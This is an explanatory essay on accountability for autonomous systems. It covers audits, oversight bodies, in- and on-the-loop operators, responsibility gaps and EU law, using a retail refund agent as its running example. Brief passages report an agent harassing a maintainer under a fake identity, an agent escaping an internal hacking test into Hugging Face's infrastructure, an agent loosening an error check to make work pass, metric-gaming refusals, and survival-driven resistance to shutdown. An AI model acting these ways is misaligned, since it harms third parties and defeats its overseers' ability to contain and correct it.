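# Accountability for autonomous systems: audits, oversight bodies and human operators

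## What does it mean to be accountable for what an autonomous system does?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include a car that brakes for a pedestrian and a trading program that places its own orders. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, and public agencies use them to calculate benefits. A newer kind is the AI agent, which runs on a language model and uses tools such as files, websites or payment systems. People harmed by these systems usually want an explanation and often want compensation, but there may be no person who made the decision they are complaining about.

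Institutions try to keep someone answerable for what an autonomous system does, mostly in three ways. They audit the system after the event, appoint committees or regulators to supervise it, and assign a person to approve or monitor its actions. All three methods predate AI. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) traces state auditors back to the Greek city states and the Egyptian kingdoms.

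### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

"Accountability" has many meanings. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, whose author counted 113 different conceptions of the term. Writers on AI often borrow a narrower definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union.

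Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, a superior or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements have to be present. An agency that puts its data online is transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable if no particular forum examines the data and questions the agency.

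Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think that explaining and debating are enough. Bovens includes them but requires only that they be possible, which distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still win redress for people. A customer waiting for $40 probably cares more about having the error corrected than about anyone's punishment. Cranefield and Oren, drawing on work about public services, list correction alongside punishment, compensation and a guarantee against repetition.

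Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. Bovens distinguishes it from control, which also covers orders, budgets and rules set in advance. A hard cap on what a program can spend, for example, is a form of control that prevents harm without anyone having to explain anything. Discussions of AI often use "oversight" for both the control exercised by a person with a stop button and the accountability process in which an auditor asks questions, but having one doesn't guarantee the other.

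### A retailer's refund agent

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to decide refunds. The agent decides 10,000 a day, averaging $40 each, and gets 0.5% of them wrong. That makes 50 wrong decisions a day, worth $2,000. This is an ordinary use of an AI agent, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses a refund agent as an example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

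Five parties surround this agent:

- The **developer** is the software company that built it. (EU law has a similar category, the "provider", for a company that puts a system on the market.)
- The **deployer** is the retailer, which put the agent to use.
- The **operator** is a supervisor in the retailer's customer-service department, who approves, monitors or can interrupt the agent's refunds, depending on how the retailer arranges the work.
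- The **auditor** is an outside firm that examines the agent's records against stated criteria.
- The **committee** is a group of the retailer's senior managers, who decide whether the agent may run and within what limits.

The autonomous system itself is not among the parties who could be held accountable. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, give two reasons: no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, add that nobody can sue it, punish it or make it feel remorse.

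Cranefield and Oren would still like software to take part in giving an account. They imagine a rescue robot whose supplies arrive late. When its human supervisor asks why, the robot reports that it gave way to another robot on a more urgent job and then ran into an unmapped obstacle. This fits with the sceptics' view. A refund agent could supply part of the account, such as an accurate record of which policy it applied and which receipt it read, and that would help everyone. But unlike the retailer, it has no money of its own to pay back and nothing to lose.

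Sometimes there is no identifiable person to hold accountable. Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident in which OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, attacked the maintainer of a software project after the maintainer rejected its contribution. The agent used a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases can leave a true responsibility gap, a harm for which no one meets the conditions for fair blame.

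### Four senses of responsibility

Responsibility connects a person or organisation to an outcome. Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, Porter and colleagues distinguish four forms of it. One bad decision can illustrate the differences between them, such as when a customer returns a faulty kettle and the refund agent rejects a claim that consumer law supports.

**Causal responsibility** concerns what caused the refusal. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The agent's output and the out-of-date returns policy that an employee loaded into the agent both pass this test. An event can have many causes, and finding one does not settle whether anybody did wrong.

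**Role responsibility** consists of the duties that come with a position. The supervisor has a duty to review complaints about refunds, even on days when nothing goes wrong. Porter and colleagues think a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A supervisor's role is badly designed if it requires checking every refund carefully and also emptying the queue by five o'clock.

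**Legal responsibility**, or liability, is an obligation to pay or be punished for a harm. The retailer owes the customer for the kettle. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's conduct just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Liability can also fall on someone who did not cause the harm, as *What's my role?* (2024) points out. The usual example is vicarious liability, where an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, which fits their account of negligence, but they also recognise vicarious liability.

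**Moral responsibility** concerns who deserves blame. Porter and colleagues argue that a person deserves blame if they helped cause the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of the care they owed others. A manager who learns that the agent is refusing valid claims, and leaves it running because the refusals save money, meets all these conditions. A supervisor who had no way of knowing about the kettle does not, because they could not reasonably have foreseen the result.

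Accountability is the process through which a forum uses evidence to work out which of these apply, and to whom. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) argues that an organisation has to keep records of how a system was built and how it ran, because without them the forum cannot connect an outcome to anyone. His main example is the first Ariane 5 rocket. In June 1996, 37 seconds after launch, a piece of its software crashed while converting a number too large for the available format. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million.

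The inquiry board spread responsibility across several functions in the programme, and no individual answered for the loss. Kroll argues, however, that the European Space Agency was certainly responsible, and that blame directed at the whole development organisation changed its engineering practices. Bovens calls this the corporate strategy, in which the forum holds the organisation to account without having to establish which official did what. The customer with the kettle can likewise pursue the retailer without knowing who loaded the wrong policy.

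**Legitimacy** is distinct from accountability. It is the rightfulness of exercising power over people, whether or not they accept it. Suppose a benefits agency can explain every decision its program makes, corrects errors promptly and satisfies its auditors. The agency is accountable, but if no law permits it to let a program cut payments, it still lacks the authority to do so. Bovens thinks accountability can indirectly help preserve or increase legitimacy.

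### In, on and over the loop

People use the metaphor of a loop loosely when they describe the operator's position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), for instance, applies "human in the loop" to anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a stricter test based on what happens if the person does nothing.

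When a human is **in the loop**, the system cannot produce its result without that person's contribution. When a human is **on the loop**, the system goes ahead by default, but the person can prevent, change or override what it does. For example, a supervisor who must click "approve" before each refund goes out is in the loop. If each refund goes out after ten minutes unless the supervisor clicks "stop", the supervisor is on the loop. The two screens may look almost identical, but if the supervisor falls asleep, no refunds go out in the first case and all of them go out in the second.

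Timing also matters, because a supervisor watching live can stop a refund before the money leaves, while one who reads yesterday's log can only change how the agent behaves from now on. Baum and Laux place both supervisors on the loop. They add an anticipatory mode, in which a person sets the limits within which the system may act, then revises them in light of the results. A position like this is often called **over the loop**, though usage varies. The retailer's committee is over the loop when it sets the maximum refund that the agent may grant by itself.

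One person can hold all of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a driver who confirms lane changes before the car makes them (in the loop) and can override the route it picks (on the loop). The car's emergency braking is too fast for any human to correct, so the driver can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Baum and Laux dispute that a person in the loop is a stronger safeguard than one on the loop, even though nothing happens without the person in the loop. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything without judging any of it is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. They define an overseer as someone who has systematic preparation for the job and is in a position to monitor the system and intervene. A well-placed person on the loop may therefore protect people better than someone in the loop who gives only perfunctory approval.

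Organisations seem to be moving towards having humans on the loop rather than in it. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that humans are in the loop by default today, and many expected this shift. One, speaking about the energy industry, expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grew. Defence was an exception, because the law in that interviewee's country requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

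### Audits, committees and operators compared

Human operators, auditors and oversight bodies differ in how closely they follow a system's individual decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer looks across many cases for signs that the model is getting worse. A compliance officer, working from patient reports, can order the hospital to have the model retrained.

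The refund agent's operator, like the radiologist, works close to individual decisions, while the agent's committee works from a view of many decisions together. Kroll thinks review by a designated authority is most useful where nobody can write down the correct behaviour in advance, because reviewers can still tell acceptable from unacceptable conduct when they see it. Auditors have time to examine the records thoroughly but usually have little power. Bovens observes that many audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements, but depend on a parliament or a minister to force the change.

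| Arrangement | When it acts | What it can see | Can it stop an action? | Who answers if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the loop | Before each action | One request, with whatever the system displays about it | Yes, by withholding approval | The operator to the employer; the deployer to customers and regulators |
| Operator on the loop | While the system runs | Live activity, alerts and totals | Only by noticing before the action takes effect | The operator to the employer; the deployer to customers and regulators |
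| Oversight body | Before launch and at later reviews | Reports, summaries and known incidents | Rarely a single action; it may be able to restrict or suspend the system | Its members to whoever appointed them, such as a board or a legislature |
| Audit | After the event | Records, samples of decisions and management procedures | No; it can recommend changes | The auditor for the quality of the examination; the deployer for the harm |

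If an autonomous system issues 50 mistaken refunds in one day, an operator looking at one of them is best placed to stop it but has no particular reason to suspect the other 49. An auditor, who is better placed to see the pattern, might find all 50, but only after the money has gone.

Official guidance tends to be clearer about who is accountable than about who can intervene. When Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026, the announcement from its digital ministry, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), stressed that humans are ultimately accountable. That principle does not settle which humans. Regulators often point to the deployer, as *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports, while practitioners describe how hard it is for a deployer to monitor every agent and decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people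 responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of human control.

We therefore need to ask both who answers for what an autonomous system does and who can act in time to change it. The retailer can reasonably be held to answer for the refund agent, but on an ordinary afternoon, with thousands of refunds going out, there may be no one who can realistically intervene in time.

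## Can an autonomous system cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

Someone is responsible for most wrong decisions by an automated refund agent, such as a manager who leaves it running because refusals save money. Responsibility is harder to assign when everybody did their job. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle "stopped working after I descaled it", and the agent treats this as an admission of misuse and refuses a valid claim. The developer tested the agent properly, the retailer loaded the right policy, and the supervisor had no reason to check the decision. Nobody could have predicted that this particular sentence would lead to a wrong refusal. The retailer still owes the customer the money, but it isn't obvious that anyone deserves blame.

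The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who thought that machines able to learn would make such cases common.

### The argument for a gap

In Matthias's account, responsibility depends on control, and sometimes nobody has enough of it. If you burn your house down while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A technician on Earth may have to steer a Mars rover through a sandstorm with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole, we blame no one, and society bears the loss.

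Now suppose the rover learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose a route. It falls into a hole again. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can point out that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover relied on data it collected after landing.

Matthias describes programmers losing control by degrees. Someone who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. Nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its internal numbers, so its makers can only test it and watch how it behaves. If it also learns by trial and error while in use, some mistakes are unavoidable, and its makers have to permit them.

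In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. Past a certain degree of autonomy, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Blaming the commanding officer seems more plausible, since we already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target. But if the weapon chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks, the officer would be punished for a choice they did not control. He also doubts that anyone could punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

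Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Some autonomous systems do harm that no developer, deployer or operator could sufficiently control or foresee.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, some harms leave nobody to blame.

Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. Matthias doesn't think society will give up learning machines, and wants moral practice and the law to adapt.

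Few have challenged Premise 3, though *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, does. Sparrow had considered docking a robot's wages or locking it up, but argued that this would count as punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy. He argued that such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

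The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which doesn't require the machine to keep learning in use. A refund agent's model can stay fixed for months and still respond unpredictably to what customers type.

### Four gaps in one refusal

People complain about more than the lack of someone to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps, and the refused kettle claim can illustrate all of them.

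Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with the **culpability gap**, in which something wrong happens and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Here, nobody could reasonably have foreseen how the agent would treat the remark about descaling.

The **moral accountability gap** is a lack of explanation. People expect one another to answer ordinary "why" questions, even when no one is looking for someone to blame. When the customer phones to ask why the claim failed, the supervisor can read out the decision but can't say what led to it. A doctor may likewise be unable to explain a diagnosis that came from an opaque program.

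Officials also have a duty to explain themselves to a public forum, and when they fail to do so there is a **public accountability gap**. A private retailer doesn't have that duty, so suppose instead that a city council uses the same agent to refund overpaid local tax. Officials who once used their own judgement now depend on what a contractor's programmers built. When councillors ask why valid claims keep failing, the officials don't know and the contractor won't disclose the design. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American welfare systems, in which private contractors could not or would not explain mistakes.

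The **active responsibility gap** arises before anything goes wrong. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and pursue good ends in one's work. A product manager at the developer may believe that her job is to make decisions faster and that wrongful refusals are the retailer's problem. The supervisor may know that she ought to check refusals but lack the training to do so, or the courage to tell her boss that the queue will have to wait.

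Closing one gap can leave the others open. A tool that highlighted the word "descaled" would help the supervisor answer the customer after the refusal, but it would not help anyone foresee it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that someone can be culpable for a system that nobody can explain, as when a car executive puts a vehicle on the road knowing that it is unpredictable. The active gap looks like the most useful of the four to work on, because closing it might prevent the refusal.

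### Many hands

Everyone involved can also escape blame for a harm because too many people contributed to it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The problem is much older than AI and can arise in a ministry that uses only paper forms.

Suppose four changes together raise the refund agent's error rate from 0.5% to 2%, or from 50 wrong decisions a day to 200. The language model's supplier changed a setting, the developer cut a day from its testing, the retailer reworded the agent's instructions to sound firmer, and a manager shortened the time allowed for reviews. Each change was defensible and would have done little harm by itself, and each party can truthfully say that the other three contributed.

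Autonomous systems tend to increase the number of parties that contribute to a harm. For an automated car, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count the driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, observe that in robot fleets even the insurer and the regulator can end up accusing each other.

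The phrase "many hands" covers two different problems. In the first, somebody did something seriously wrong but investigators cannot work out who, so better records would help. In the second, investigators have complete records and find only four small faults, none of them in proportion to 150 extra wrong decisions a day. Better records would not help in that case, because there is no larger fault to find.

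A forum can sometimes avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation responsible, as the Ariane 5 inquiry in effect did. That is easier within one retailer than across a model supplier, a developer and a retailer whose contracts each assign the checking to the others.

### Is somebody responsible after all?

Several philosophers reject premise 2, or at least think it is true far less often than Matthias supposed. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Nyholm (2017) questions whether machines are as independent as the argument assumes. Automated cars and military robots work with people who start, supervise and manage them, so it is misleading to treat the machine as acting alone when deciding who is to blame.

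In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) make a related complaint about the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a program that runs without a prompt at every step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. When an agent deletes a company's live systems, calling its behaviour autonomous can end the inquiry before it reaches the person who gave the agent permission to delete things.

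*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts how an AI agent escaped from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability in July 2026 and broke into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no human directed each one. But OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced exploits, had weakened its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. People can reasonably disagree about whether those choices were careless, but they can still trace the break-in to human decisions.

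This reply shifts the search for blame to an earlier decision. That works well when the earlier decision was reckless, but in the kettle case the earlier decisions were careful, so there is nothing in them to condemn.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer define a responsibility gap as a case where blaming someone seems fitting but no candidate deserves it, or the candidates deserve too little blame. If everyone took proper care, blame may not be fitting, and the refusal would then be an accident, like the collapse of a well-built bridge. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller use the same comparison, but they accept that there is a gap and argue that it doesn't matter, provided that the risk was as low as technology allowed and fairly shared.

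Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have long-established standards for bridges, but nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care with an AI agent, and leaving that to technical experts would let the people with most to lose set the standard. They note that courts in English-speaking countries once deferred heavily to doctors about what counted as medical negligence, and have since become less willing to do so.

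Another question is how much foresight blame requires. Matthias considers statistical knowledge (for example, that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance) and dismisses it because it doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will perform well. That seems too quick. A retailer that knows its agent gets 0.5% of decisions wrong knows that about 50 customers will have a problem tomorrow, even if it can't tell which ones. That is enough to give it a duty to provide an easy appeal, and it deserves blame if it doesn't. If it does, and the customer with the kettle gets the money back within a day, only a small responsibility gap remains.

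### Volunteering to be responsible

Another reply is to dispute premise 1. Perhaps a person can become responsible for something they didn't control by agreeing to be. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks it goes too far to have people agree to blame and punishment. He proposes that they can instead make themselves answerable for the harm, even after it has happened.

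Kiener's version is easier to defend. Suppose the retailer's head of customer service announces that she will answer for every refusal. The customer now has a named person who must find out what happened, apologise and put it right. That closes much of the moral accountability gap. But the announcement doesn't change what she knew or could have done on the day of the refusal, so if premise 1 is correct, she deserves no more blame than before. Punishing her would satisfy the customer's anger but would be no fairer than punishing Sparrow's officer.

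There's also a practical worry that people may not volunteer freely. An executive with a large salary and the power to switch the agent off can freely accept this role, but a supervisor who has to sign a form to keep her job has less choice. Organisations already tend to let blame fall on operators. A blunter legal method is to make a company pay whether or not anyone was at fault.

### Are some gaps worth having?

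Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that autonomous systems can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, but denies that this is always bad. Some choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it will be troubled by her decision for years, however well she makes it. People sometimes cope by handing such choices to somebody else, who then carries the burden. Danaher suggests that handing them to a machine could reduce that burden, because the machine has no conscience. We get that benefit only if we don't look for a human to blame for the machine's choice.

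Danaher's argument is persuasive for a narrow class of cases. The kettle case involves no tragic choice, because the retailer could have paid, and the retailer would benefit if nobody were at fault for the refusal. In the hospital case, the argument gives the doctor some relief. But somebody chose the rule by which the program allocates beds, so the families can fairly ask for the reasons, and the hospital should give them.

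Peter Königs holds that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but that these need not be a problem. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne replies that the idea of a harmless gap is incoherent, because calling something a gap implies that something is missing that ought to be there. He may be right about the word, but Danaher could give it up and say that in tragic cases blame is absent and we are better off without it. Whether we are better off depends on what blame does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it gives people a reason to be careful, helps victims win compensation, and gives resentment a legitimate target. They warn that when blame disappears, people may look for a scapegoat.

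### Designing the gap away

One can also try to build systems for which premise 2 is false. Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons were already calling this "meaningful human control", without saying exactly what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to develop a theory of it that engineers could use. Like Baum and Laux, they don't think having a person in the loop is enough.

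The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this idea and treat the machine, and the people and procedures around it, as part of the decision process. They arrive at two necessary conditions.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system that gives the right answers can still fail this requirement if its answers would not change when those facts do. For example, one image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

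**Tracing** requires at least one designer or user of the system who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

A refund agent could pass the tracking test and fail the tracing test. Suppose it pays valid claims and refuses invalid ones across a wide range of products and phrasings, with rare mistakes on claims written in Welsh. The tracking test allows a reasonable level of error. The developer's engineers know about the Welsh problem but regard the agent's use as the retailer's business. The supervisor knows she answers for refunds but believes the agent handles every language equally well. Nobody both understands the agent's limits and recognizes their own responsibility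 for its use, as the tracing test requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it, and they count it as a responsibility gap.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the agent learned to refuse claims with dimly lit photographs because most of the fraudulent claims in its training data had them. The head of customer service wants valid claims paid. She has read the test report and knows she will have to answer for the results, but she launches the agent anyway to meet a Christmas deadline. Tracking fails because the agent responds to lighting instead of to whether the kettle is broken, but tracing succeeds, and she is to blame.

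The theory leaves open whose reasons a system must track. If the head of customer service had wanted to cheat people, an agent that refused valid claims would have tracked her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon has meaningful control over it, and is guilty for that reason. So the two conditions can help ensure that someone is to blame, but they can't make a system behave decently.

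Tracing is also demanding for the people involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a former war-crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, on what a general would need to consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A retail manager has easier questions to consider, but probably less time and training for them.

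### Consequences that never reach the machine

Suppose the design works, and someone is rightly to blame for every wrong refusal. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that accountability would still be incomplete, because punishment and loss fall on the people and organisations around an AI agent and never on the component that selected the action. DeBardeleben calls this **accountability asymmetry**.

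A scientist whose physics simulation keeps failing could make it finish by loosening a check that exists to catch errors. She knows that a colleague may notice and that she could lose her standing, and this affects her before she changes anything. An AI agent with the same task can take the same shortcut. Engineers may later retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but it has no career to protect when it acts. It might predict that the change would hide a fault, but that is different from having to live with the consequences.

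DeBardeleben partly agrees with the possible objection that nobody expects an autopilot to fear for its job, and that holding the companies responsible is enough. The asymmetry is not a responsibility gap, because the deployer can be fully responsible while it persists. But the threat of a lawsuit affects the agent's next action only if it has already led the company to add a control that operates beforehand, such as a narrower permission or a second approval. Otherwise the threat matters mainly in the review after an incident.

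DeBardeleben also does not recommend building machines that care about being punished. A system with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its defects or resist being switched off, which would be a worse problem than the one its owners were trying to solve.

The contrast with people is easy to exaggerate. DeBardeleben concedes that deterrence often works poorly on people and that training can make a model behave much better. A model trained to treat customers fairly may do so more reliably than a clerk who fears punishment. The difference matters most when the task and the rule conflict. If the retailer scores its refund agent on how quickly it closes claims, refusing them may be the fastest way to a good score. A clerk with the same target would at least have some reason to hold back, because her name would be on the file if the customer complained. The retailer could restore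 some of that pressure by requiring an employee to sign every refusal above $100 before it goes out.

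## How does the law divide responsibility among developer, deployer and operator?

A retailer that makes an employee sign every large refusal has chosen who will answer for it. Legislators and courts make similar choices for whole industries, usually without first finding out who deserves blame. They may order companies to build controls into a system and hire people to use them, or give the affected person a right to a human decision. They may make a manufacturer pay even if it was careful, forbid defendants to blame the machine, or name in advance a company that will take over the driver's responsibility. Armed forces place the responsibility on commanders.

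Most of these laws cover only certain systems or certain kinds of harm, and an ordinary refund agent falls outside several of them.

### Designing for oversight and staffing it

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as lifts or medical devices. Others are used in fields that the Act lists in an annex, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The list covers a program that decides whether someone keeps a disability benefit, but not one that decides whether a shop refunds a purchase.

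The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system runs. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the log must at least contain the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. The Act sets no such list for other systems, so a benefits program could log every decision with a time stamp and no reasons, and lawyers could dispute whether that complied.

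The developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
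- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

Under a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work, where a false match could seriously harm someone.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign human oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed as high-risk makes or helps make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the developer and the regulator and suspend use.

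These articles put no duty on the person supervising the system. (The Act uses "operator" to mean companies.) That seems right, since the supervisor doesn't choose her own training or workload. But Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. A benefits office could put one trained official in charge of 10,000 decisions a day, give her a stop button, and claim to have complied. A regulator could answer that Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk. Experiments would have to show whether anyone can do what Article 14 requires, even with good staffing.

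None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They left the wording of Articles 12 and 14 alone, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows. The new dates are:

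- 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products.

The duties don't apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. In November 2027, an employer could buy a program for screening job applicants and run it unaltered for years without the duties applying. But systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

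The delay also affects the right, under Article 86 of the Act, to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. According to a Council of the EU document on the original proposal, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so for now the right covers no decisions. Even once the duties start, the Act relies on regulators and fines to enforce them and does not give a person who lost a benefit a claim for compensation.

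### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. It held that the article applies when there is a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and its effects are serious enough. Article 22 then prohibits the decision, even if nobody complains, unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the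 person can still demand human intervention, give their side of the story and contest the result.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

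This is a problem of many hands that a court could address. If only the lender had made a decision, OQ had no right to an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA. The lender might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 this way, and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

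So the company that produced the score was accountable for it, even though another company sent the refusal letter. After the ruling, the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception (Court of Justice of the EU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

Under the ruling, even if a bank employee had handled every one of those refusals, the score would still have been the decision as long as the employee nearly always followed it. The judges did not set a threshold or say what an employee must do for a decision to stop being automated. The result rested on a factual finding about how banks behave, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site. A lender whose staff overrule the score in a third of cases would have a much better argument.

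Data protection authorities have tried to describe what counts as real human involvement. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's AEPD recommends examining the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The Dutch authority wants human intervention to have a practical purpose, not merely a symbolic one, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). It also expects the person to consider relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used, as Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports.

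The last of these is probably the most useful test. A loan officer who sees only the score has no basis for disagreeing with it, while one who can call the applicant may learn that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. Still, this is guidance from regulators, and a court could disagree.

Article 22 may also change. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) complained that the European Commission had proposed, in a separate package of amendments, to loosen the article's prohibition, which now has limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member governments appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the GDPR changes as proposals in mid-November,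 so the text that the court interpreted remains the law.

### Paying without fault

Neither law settles who pays when a machine causes damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

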